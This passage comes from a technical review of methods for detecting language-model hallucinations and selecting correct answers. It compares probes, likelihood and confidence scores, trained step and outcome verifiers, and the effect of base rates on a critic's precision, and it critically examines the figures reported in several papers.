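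Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer well between datasets of the same format, and they cite the 0.73 for transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench. However, they classify these two datasets as having different formats.

### Problems in the PARALLAX numbers

The paper contradicts itself on several scores.

| Score | Main results table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
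| Text similarity on HaluBench | 0.77 | about 0.50 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 and 0.40 |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 |

A method that measures how much activations vary across ten answers to the same question scores 0.78 on RAGTruth but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain the low score by saying that models repeat popular myths confidently, so low variation goes with wrong answers on TruthfulQA. That explanation would fit an untrained score, but this method includes a classifier fitted to labels, which should have learned whether low variation indicates right or wrong answers. Both scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

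The other RAGTruth scores are close to chance. The sample has 500 answers, split 153 to 347 between the two labels. A detector that guesses at random would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55 if tested on all 500 answers, and between 0.38 and 0.62 if tested on only a held-out fifth. SAPLMA's 0.46 is therefore consistent with guessing and does not mean that it ranked answers backwards.

The contradiction over text similarity matters more, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of shortcuts. They describe its answers as freely generated, which is at best partly true. HaluBench's developer, Patronus AI, produced hard-to-detect wrong answers by altering the meaning of existing responses. The company's documentation for its own detector, *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)*, lists HaluEval and RAGTruth among HaluBench's sources. The overlap with HaluEval could explain why a probe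 trained on HaluEval did well on HaluBench.

HaluBench is also an odd test of factual memory. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) reports that each entry includes a passage that the answer should follow, and that only 9,616 of about 15,000 answers had at least three tokens. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that detection on HaluBench was about as good with 20 labelled examples as with hundreds. This could be because errors are very clear in the activations, but it would also happen if altered answers had an obvious style. SAPLMA's 0.91 on HaluBench is therefore weak evidence that it can detect natural mistakes.

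### When the model scores its own answers

The PARALLAX version of TruthfulQA contains 817 true and 817 false answers, all taken from the dataset's reference answers and none written by Llama-3.3-70B. The model's log-probability therefore measured how likely it was to produce other people's sentences, which depends heavily on their wording.

Li and colleagues had each model answer the questions and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with the reference answers. The table gives AUROC (50 is random guessing) for three Llama models. TriviaQA contains quiz questions with usually short answers.

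| Signal | TriviaQA, 3B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B | TruthfulQA, 3B | TruthfulQA, 8B | TruthfulQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 83 | 91 | 79 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| P(True) | 76 | 88 | 86 | 59 | 55 | 65 |
| SelfCheckGPT (inference version) | 85 | 92 | 72 | 66 | 67 | 63 |
| Semantic entropy | 79 | 71 | 70 | 54 | 55 | 57 |
| SAPLMA | 83 | 92 | 87 | 75 | 77 | 81 |

On quiz questions, perplexity, which needs no labels, does as well as SAPLMA for the two smaller models. It is eight points behind for the 70B model and nine to ten points behind for two Qwen3 models. Likelihood suits short answers because a name or a date can be worded in few ways. The model also wrote the answer itself, so a low probability probably reflects uncertainty about the fact more than an unfamiliar style.

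Perplexity is much weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions that models may repeat with confidence. The test is also small, with 154 answers for the 3B model, where the 95% confidence interval for perplexity runs from 46 to 64. Li and colleagues choose the direction of each score after seeing the test results, so no detector can score below 50. On a test of this size, a detector that guessed at random would average about 54, so semantic entropy's scores of 54 to 57 are not evidence that it works. Perplexity's score of 66 for the 70B model is harder to explain by chance.

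Semantic entropy may have done badly partly because Li and colleagues weighted each sampled answer in proportion to its total likelihood, without correcting for length. If one answer has a log-likelihood of −20 and another −30, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the entropy is close to 0 even if the two answers disagree completely. This problem gets worse as the answers differ more in length, so semantic entropy may do better with equal weights.

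Model type cannot explain the disagreement over perplexity, because both studies used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed the model to 4-bit precision, but that alone seems unlikely to remove the signal.

The effects of answer length and choice of judge are often hard to separate. *Semantic Entropy Probes* asks models for the briefest possible answers in one test and for complete sentences, about six times as long, in another. It scores the short answers by their word overlap with a reference answer and uses GPT-4 to compare the sentences with the reference. If a detector does worse on the sentences, the cause could be either the length or the judge.

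### Labels matter more than the probe's name

The two benchmarks also give different results for probes. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, a probe called MIND scored 0.53 in *PARALLAX* and 0.83 in *OpenHalDet*. Semantic entropy probes scored 0.52 and 0.78, respectively. These gaps are far larger than those between probe designs within *PARALLAX*, such as SAPLMA (0.75) and DRIFT (0.73).

The training labels probably explain most of this. MIND's original design avoids human labels, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu followed it by training the probe on labels derived from the model's own entropy. Li and colleagues instead trained both MIND and the semantic entropy probe, which was designed to predict semantic entropy, on answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked correct or wrong. In effect, they turned both into versions of SAPLMA. Probes with the same name could therefore give very different results depending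 on how developers trained them.

Tests of a detector also need labels that match the answers being tested. SAPLMA scored between 70 and 78 on RAGTruth for the four models tested in *OpenHalDet*, but 46 on the same scale in *PARALLAX*. In *OpenHalDet*, the models wrote new answers to RAGTruth's prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. *PARALLAX* used labels that people had given to older models' answers, so either Llama-3.3-70B processed those older answers or the labels did not match the text. Activations may reveal less about errors in text that another model wrote, but the evidence is too thin to be sure.

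Some of SAPLMA's advantage on TruthfulQA in *PARALLAX* could come from the wording of the reference answers, since simple classifiers can partly separate the true ones from the false ones without the question. That can't explain SAPLMA's score of 81 in *OpenHalDet*, where the model wrote the answers. SAPLMA beat perplexity on TruthfulQA for all three Llama models there, so trained probes do seem to have an advantage on these questions.

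### Statements about things the model has never seen

A probe with only the classes "true" and "false" has to put every statement into one of them, even a statement about which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested what happens to such statements. They wrote roughly 22,700 short statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. Some were true and some were false. Others used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned whether they were true.

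In one study, researchers tested six methods on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the methods were common two-class probes that read the last token. The researchers let these probes abstain by labeling a statement "neither" when the evidence did not clearly favor one class. The probes still often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence. They also did badly on subjects they had not been trained on, and in some tests they did worse than simply asking the model. But when asked, models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

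The researchers' own probe looks for the tokens where a statement becomes true or false. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can settle the matter. The method works in three steps:

1. It treats the statement as a collection of tokens and trains a classifier to find the few that carry the signal.
2. It keeps only high-scoring tokens from the part of the statement that settles its truth.
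3. It trains a second classifier on those tokens.

The three-class probe computes separate scores for "true", "false" and "neither", then combines them into probabilities. It was more accurate than the two-class probes and transferred better to new subjects. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false".

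Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the "true" direction affects what models write. They shifted the activations along it and measured whether correct continuations responded differently from random ones. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their probe and 0.16 for the weakest common probe. Another common probe reached 0.41 but transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can influence a model's output and still be an unreliable detector.

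The extra class matters for a filter, which should reject invented facts even when the model has no evidence against them. But a probe could learn to recognise strange-looking made-up names, such as "Staakess", instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples. They also used short statements built from templates, so it is uncertain how well their probe would work on model-written answers.

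### Finding the wrong part of a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, only a few of them wrong. A single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones, so some detectors score each name, date or token separately. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests this approach on long answers to factual prompts. The recall column below shows the share of errors caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of the correct items. Every row uses Llama-3.3-70B.

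| Signal | AUROC | Recall of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 29% |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 34% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe with added trainable weights in the model (LoRA) | 0.93 | 78% |

Perplexity detects wrong answers to factual questions much better than guessing, but the probes catch about twice as many. If 20% of the items in a text are wrong, removing everything that perplexity flags would raise the valid share from 80% to about 85%, while removing everything that the linear probe flags would raise it to 92%. Either method would also discard a tenth of the valid items.

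Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its results differ widely between two papers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.51 on three datasets with Qwen2.5-7B, while *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports 0.73 to 0.74 with two Llama models.

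The Qwen study took its training data from an existing collection of annotated long answers. If its test answers also came from other models, Qwen's entropy would measure how predictable their text was to Qwen, as Llama's log-probability did for Llama in *PARALLAX*. The difference could also come from the model or the datasets. Probes worked with both model families. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 to 0.85 on long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

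The labels in this work come from a language model that searches the web to check each name or date. Their accuracy therefore depends on the search, and a correct but obscure fact could be labeled an error.

A detector can also score every token from the text alone, without the generator's activations. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained such detectors from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four other language models marked the faulty passages in solutions that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and the researchers combined the marks into a score for each token. Wrong tokens are rare, so the training gives them more weight. If 5% of tokens are wrong, an error on one of them counts 19 times as much as an error on a correct token.

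The detectors were trained and mainly tested on mathematics, so the results are only weak evidence of how well they would detect wrong factual answers. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the smallest detector reached an F1 of 64 at identifying wrong tokens. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, reached 55 when prompted to find the errors. The small detector also wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, and about 11% on the harder AIME 2025 problems. The 8-billion-parameter version reduced these rates to about 1% and 4%. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels, so the scores measure agreement with those two models, though human raters rated the quality of the mathematics labels 4.63 out of 5.

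## How do likelihood and trained verifiers compare on mathematics and code?

A program can usually check a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing its final answer with the known one, and can check code by running tests. These checks provide labels without human raters, so researchers can train verifiers on far more examples than West and colleagues could pay for. When a new problem has no known answer or tests, a user has to rely on likelihood or a verifier.

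Most experiments in this field sample many solutions to one problem from a model, select one answer, and report how often that answer is right. The simplest way to select an answer is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Majority voting, like the confidence measure of Nakkiran and colleagues, relies on the model's total probability for an answer rather than the likelihood of any one text.

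### Training on sampled solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. They trained their verifiers in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 training problems.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and a program labelled each solution by its final answer.
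3. They trained a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the one with the highest verifier score became the answer. With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned generator with 175 billion parameters that answered once. Adding the verifier therefore helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports a similar gain for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 68.2% to 81.5%.

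The system with the verifier had 100 attempts at each problem and the other had only one, so part of the gain could come from sampling alone. But when Cobbe and colleagues took a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions, accuracy was best with only the top three to five of the 100, so the verifier's ranking added information that a vote among all the samples would lack. Accuracy began to fall with more than 400 samples, probably because they included wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

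Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may often use rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. They also found that verifiers gave no benefit when the training set was small, and they attribute this to overfitting.

### Judging the outcome or every step

The verifiers trained on GSM8K are outcome verifiers, because their labels depend only on the final answer, however bad the reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared this method with a step verifier, which estimates the chance that each step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product:

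score = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct) × … × P(last step correct)

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The product also penalises length, as raw likelihood does, since 30 steps at 0.98 give only 0.55.

To train the step verifier, people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers chose many solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

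The generator and both verifiers were fine-tuned from GPT-4's base model. On 500 competition problems, the outcome verifier did slightly better than majority voting, while the step verifier did much better and solved 78.2%. The step verifier's lead grew as the number of candidate solutions increased. The table shows accuracy (%) on newer exams, with 100 candidates per problem.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Step verifier |
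|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The outcome verifier did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. Its small overall lead comes from the AMC, a harder competition where the most common answer was usually wrong. A verifier can help more there because it can choose an answer that only a few samples reach.

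The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller verifiers on one shared set of solutions. Step labels from the large step verifier again worked best. Outcome labels from the same large verifier came next, ahead of labels from checking the final answer, probably because the large verifier rejected some solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

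Having people label each step is expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several substitutes, including Math-Shepherd, which samples continuations from each step and checks how many reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step might score 0.75. The score estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, so an incorrect step can still score well because the model can sometimes recover from a mistake.

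### Writing out the reasoning before the verdict

Some newer verifiers write an explanation before giving a verdict. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to write a rationale for each step and then label the step valid or invalid. The training labels came from Gemini 3 Pro, which had the correct final answer when it labelled the steps. The trained verifier also needs that answer, so it can check the reasoning on solved problems but can't filter answers to problems whose answers are unknown.

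A written verdict often ends in a score from 1 to 5, which produces many ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) breaks them by using the probability the model gives to each possible score:

expected score = Σ s · P(s)

A model's expected score can differ between two attempts even when its most likely score is the same. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the expected score is 4.4. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the expected score is 4.2. In 100 comparisons of one correct and one flawed attempt at a database task, the expected score ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times on a 5-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. Across pairs of attempts more generally, finer scales raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

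### Confidence in the tokens of a solution

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score the model's whole distribution at each position instead of only the token it wrote. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) · Σ log(V · P(token j at position i)), summed over all i and j

Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it rises as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition problems, correct solutions had higher self-certainty on average. Perplexity did not clearly separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it gave better scores to responses that never reached an answer.

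Even so, choosing the solution with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than majority voting on problems with a clear final answer. Kang and colleagues combine the two methods. They rank the N solutions by self-certainty and give the solution at rank r a vote worth (N − r + 1)^p, where the user chooses p. Suppose there are six solutions, and the top one gives the answer 7, the next two give 12 and the last three give 15. Self-certainty alone picks 7 and majority voting picks 15. With p = 1, the totals for 7, 12 and 15 are 6, 9 and 6, so 12 wins. They report that this weighted vote consistently beat majority voting on reasoning tasks.

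*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepConf, a method that computes a similar confidence from only the most probable tokens at each position. One mistake can ruin a long solution without changing its average confidence much, so DeepConf also measures confidence over parts of the text, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretch of that length. It then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of solutions and weights their votes by confidence.

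The table shows the accuracy (%) of majority voting, first over all 512 solutions and then over only the 10% with the most confident endings. The first four sets come from mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 93.3 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
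| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 → 89.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 72.2 → 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 89.4 | 92.9 → 88.9 | – |

The average gain is 2.3 points, mostly because DeepSeek-8B gains 5.5. The other two models gain about half a point each. AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The researchers repeated each test 64 times, but always on the same problems, so the repeats can't show whether the gains would hold on other problems. Weighting votes by average confidence without discarding any solutions changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

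Confidence may be more useful for saving computation. Fu and colleagues also stopped solutions early when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and stopped sampling once the answers largely agreed. The stricter version generated 44 to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting, and its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher.

Some of this signal may only reflect the length of the solution. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

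| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence over 2,048 tokens | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| The same, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |

A longer solution has more chances to contain a stretch of low confidence, so its minimum confidence tends to be lower even if nothing is wrong. Shorter solutions are also more often right, so this effect of length makes the minimum appear to detect errors. Mallappa found no consistent gain from filtering solutions by confidence before the vote, and stopping solutions early was no better than sampling fewer of them.

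This result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare. Confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, which gave DeepConf some of its best results, does not use a minimum, so it may be less affected by this problem. Anyone who uses token confidence should still first check that it does better than preferring short solutions.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

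Likelihood can also guide the writing itself. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to sample from a sharpened version of a base model's distribution:

sharpened P(x) ∝ P(x)^α, with α = 4

If one solution is twice as probable as another, sharpening with α = 4 makes it 16 times as probable. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities without accounting for what can follow. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.5, or another token with probability 0.1. A has only one continuation, while B has two equally likely ones, so the complete texts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.25. With α = 2, lowering the temperature favours B, which has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 against 0.4² = 0.16 for A. Sharpening whole texts favours A, which has a weight of 0.16 against 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for B, because A leads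 to the most probable complete text.

Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it, without labels or a verifier. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It is more likely to keep the new version if that version has a higher likelihood, calculated over every token in the text so far. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

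The table compares accuracy (%) with that of the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks whose solutions are judged by tests.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
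| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Sharpening comes within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for the Qwen models and beats it on code. The 60-point lead in the last row is misleading, because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at code. Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling on MATH-500 comes from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, while the full method generates about nine times as many tokens.

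In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that power samplers never reach the sharpened distribution and work simply by selecting probable text. They tested a much simpler method that generates 16 solutions at low temperature and keeps the one with the lowest mean negative log-likelihood per token. Across three models, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.6 to 4.1 points over a single low-temperature solution and changed accuracy on GPQA by between −0.7 and +1.4 points. Likelihood is therefore a useful but weak way to choose among solutions.

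When Talwar and colleagues trained a base model to match the sharpened distribution closely, its answers became far too short, because short texts have higher likelihoods. The same training did not cause this problem in an instruction-tuned model, and it produced better results on that model than any other method they tried.

Sharpened sampling falls further behind reinforcement learning when the competing models are better trained. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that it gained 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling on MATH-500 but stayed about ten points below models trained with reinforcement learning. It gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. The models trained with reinforcement learning had learned from automatic checks of their answers, so these results are also evidence that likelihood can't replace the information from those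 checks.

### Choosing among the same candidates

The most informative experiments apply several scores to the same set of solutions. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 solutions per AIME problem. They used each score to select an answer both by discarding the lower-scoring half and weighting the remaining votes by score, and by taking the highest-scoring solution. The accuracies below (%) are averages over two models, Qwen3-4B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, and two years of AIME.

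| Score | Weighted vote | Single best solution |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote, or a random solution) | 62.6 | 48.8 |
| Token confidence (DeepConf) | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| The model's own yes-or-no verdict | 63.8 | – |
| AceMath-RM, outcome verifier | 57.9 | – |
| VersaPRM, step verifier | 63.1 | 44.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, step verifier | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM, step verifier | 64.0 | 57.3 |
| Verifier trained on the same model's solutions | 68.3 | 59.4 |

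Using token confidence to pick one solution was barely more accurate than choosing at random, and on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B it was less accurate. Two of the step verifiers and the model-specific verifier improved on a random choice by 8 to 12 points. Math-Shepherd's lead needs checking because its single-solution results are unusually close to its voting results. On average, picking a single solution by any of the scores was less accurate than a plain vote.

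In the weighted vote, the ready-made verifiers add little, and AceMath-RM makes the result worse. Zhuang and colleagues' own verifier, which they trained separately for each generator, clearly performs best. It works much like a hidden-state probe. A special token switches on a small set of extra weights that use the model's stored activations to estimate whether the solution so far is correct. The labels come only from final answers. During training, the target starts at 0.5 and moves steadily towards 1 for a right solution or 0 for a wrong one.

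This verifier had an advantage over the ready-made ones because it was trained on output from the generator it judges, as was West and colleagues' critic for commonsense statements. The verifier still has much room for improvement, because at least one of the 128 solutions was right for 82% of the problems.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares ways of selecting an answer on problems where the samples included both right and wrong answers. A trained selector improved on majority voting much more on Countdown, a number puzzle, than on GSM8K. On Countdown, majority voting was right 75.3% of the time, selection by the generator's own confidence 75.7%, and the trained selector 96.9%. On GSM8K, the figures were 75.4%, 63.1% and 76.5%.

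On GSM8K problems where most samples were right, voting chose the right answer 99.7% of the time and the trained selector 92.7%. Where most samples were wrong, voting was right only 19.3% of the time and the selector about 39%, a figure inferred from the reported averages. A verifier is therefore most useful on problems that the generator usually gets wrong. Users can't identify these problems in advance, but low agreement among the samples is a reasonable warning.

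A user who needs high precision can also leave some problems unanswered. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier that certifies solutions step by step with a rule that accepts an answer only if eight samples from Qwen3-14B all agree. Over three runs, the verifier accepted 105 answers, and 92 were right (87.6% precision). On the same problems, the unanimity rule accepted 35 answers, and 29 were right (82.9%). With about 35 accepted answers per run, this difference in precision amounts to fewer than two problems.

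The verifier generated roughly 45,000 tokens per problem, and the eight samples totaled roughly 42,000. But the verifier also read about 72,000 tokens, compared with about 6,000 for the samples. If reading a token took as much compute as generating one, the verifier's compute would be enough for 19 samples. Agreement between samples is therefore a strong alternative to a verifier even when precision matters most.

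### Multiplying likelihood by a verifier's score

A filter does not have to choose between the two signals. LEVER, which Ni and colleagues introduced in 2023 for generated code, runs each candidate program and gives the result to a trained verifier. It then multiplies the verifier's score by the generator's probability:

score = P(program | task) × P(correct | task, program, result)

If one program has a likelihood of 0.020 and a verifier score of 0.3, and another has 0.008 and 0.9, the products are 0.0060 and 0.0072. The second program therefore ranks higher despite its lower likelihood. LEVER also adds up the products of all programs that return the same result, so different ways of writing the same calculation count toward one total.

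A vote weighted by verifier scores does nearly the same thing without computing likelihoods. Probable solutions are sampled more often, so adding up their verifier scores also combines the two signals. With Zhuang and colleagues' verifier, this vote beat choosing the single highest-scoring solution by nine points, but Lightman and colleagues found that it did not noticeably improve on their step verifier alone. Voting probably helps by limiting the damage when a verifier gives a wrong solution a very high score, so it helps less when the verifier rarely does this.

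Programs can also be selected by a vote on their outputs, even when the correct outputs are unknown. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs, groups those that return identical outputs, and favours programs in large groups. But a random input may not trigger a bug, in which case right and wrong programs agree and the vote cannot distinguish them. The paper therefore trains a verifier to write inputs on which the candidates' outputs differ, then runs the programs on those inputs for the vote.

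### Written proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare or vote on, so its reasoning needs checking directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier on experts' grades to identify problems in a proof and score it. The verifier could give the right score but justify it with a flaw that doesn't exist, so a further check, called meta-verification, assesses whether reported flaws are real. The proof generator also learns to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

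As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to grade. The developers therefore use more computation for verification and turn the results into new labels, without further human grading. This keeps the supply of labels growing, but if the verifier consistently misses a type of error, proofs with that error could be mislabeled.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean now certify frontier results in mathematics, so trained verifiers matter most where no such check exists. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label individual steps, then uses those labels to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical language. The labels cost less than expert grades and are better grounded than labels from another model. However, each step must be translated into Lean's formal language before Lean can check it, so a bad translation could give a valid step the wrong label.

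## Does a critic's threshold hold on new models, new domains and heavily searched output?

A threshold that works well on one set of outputs can give much lower precision on another. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of valid outputs and 10% of invalid ones. If 20% of the outputs are valid, 69% of those it accepts are valid. If only 5% are valid, precision falls to 32%.

### When valid outputs become rarer

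By the odds formula, acceptance by this critic multiplies the odds that an output is valid by 9, whatever the base rate. To get back to 69% precision in the second case, the critic would have to accept about 2% of invalid outputs instead of 10%. Recall and AUROC stay the same as the base rate falls, so neither measure shows the drop in precision.

The critic accepts 26% of the output in the first case and 14% in the second, which gives some warning that the base rate has changed. If the critic still accepts 90% of valid statements and 10% of invalid ones, a user can calculate the new share of valid statements without labelling anything: (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. It is doubtful that those two rates still hold when the generator or the subject has changed.

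The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that detect fabricated citations when 1 to 5% of citations are fabricated. If a tool catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of genuine citations, only 8% of its flags are correct when 1% of citations are fabricated. Catching every fabrication would raise that to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%. *HALLMARK* found that changing the fabrication rate within the 1 to 5% range never changed which tool was most precise, but it affected whether any tool was precise enough to use.

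A search for new results can also lower its own base rate, because it finds the easy ones early and new valid results become rarer among later candidates. *NOVA* (2026) shows that if the critic's false-positive rate stays fixed, invalid items can come to dominate what it accepts. For example, a critic that accepts 90% of new valid results and 1% of invalid ones has 91% precision when one candidate in ten is new and valid, but 31% when one in 200 is.

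### Sampling until the critic accepts

A user with a weak generator might keep sampling until the critic accepts something. This makes it more likely that the user gets an answer, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a user who draws N samples for one problem and picks at random among those the critic accepts. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, and let t and f be the chances that the critic accepts a right sample and a wrong one. Then:

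P(success) = (tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The part in square brackets is the chance that the critic accepts at least one sample, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction tp/s is the critic's precision, which does not depend on N and is the upper limit on the success rate. The table shows the success rate when p is 5% and t is 90%.

| Samples | f = 0 | f = 1% | f = 10% |
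|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 32% |

With ten samples, a critic that accepts 1% of wrong answers does almost as well as one that accepts none. The paper proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the fraction of wrong answers the critic accepts. We can therefore treat a good critic as nearly perfect only when the search is small.

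Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the critic, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. On HumanEval, one of the two sets, they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. One faulty program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

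Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For several models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile programs. The base rate could also explain much of the pattern. A weaker model submits more wrong programs for every right one, so a larger share of its passing programs would be wrong even if the tests missed the same fraction of wrong programs from every model.

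They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a right program earns one point and a wrong program that passes loses several. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they did not penalize computation. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models.

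This is a favourable case because people wrote the tests, and the tests rejected no correct programs. Tests written by a model could also reject correct programs. But more thorough tests raise the ceiling, and a formal proof checker imposes no ceiling because it accepts no invalid proofs.

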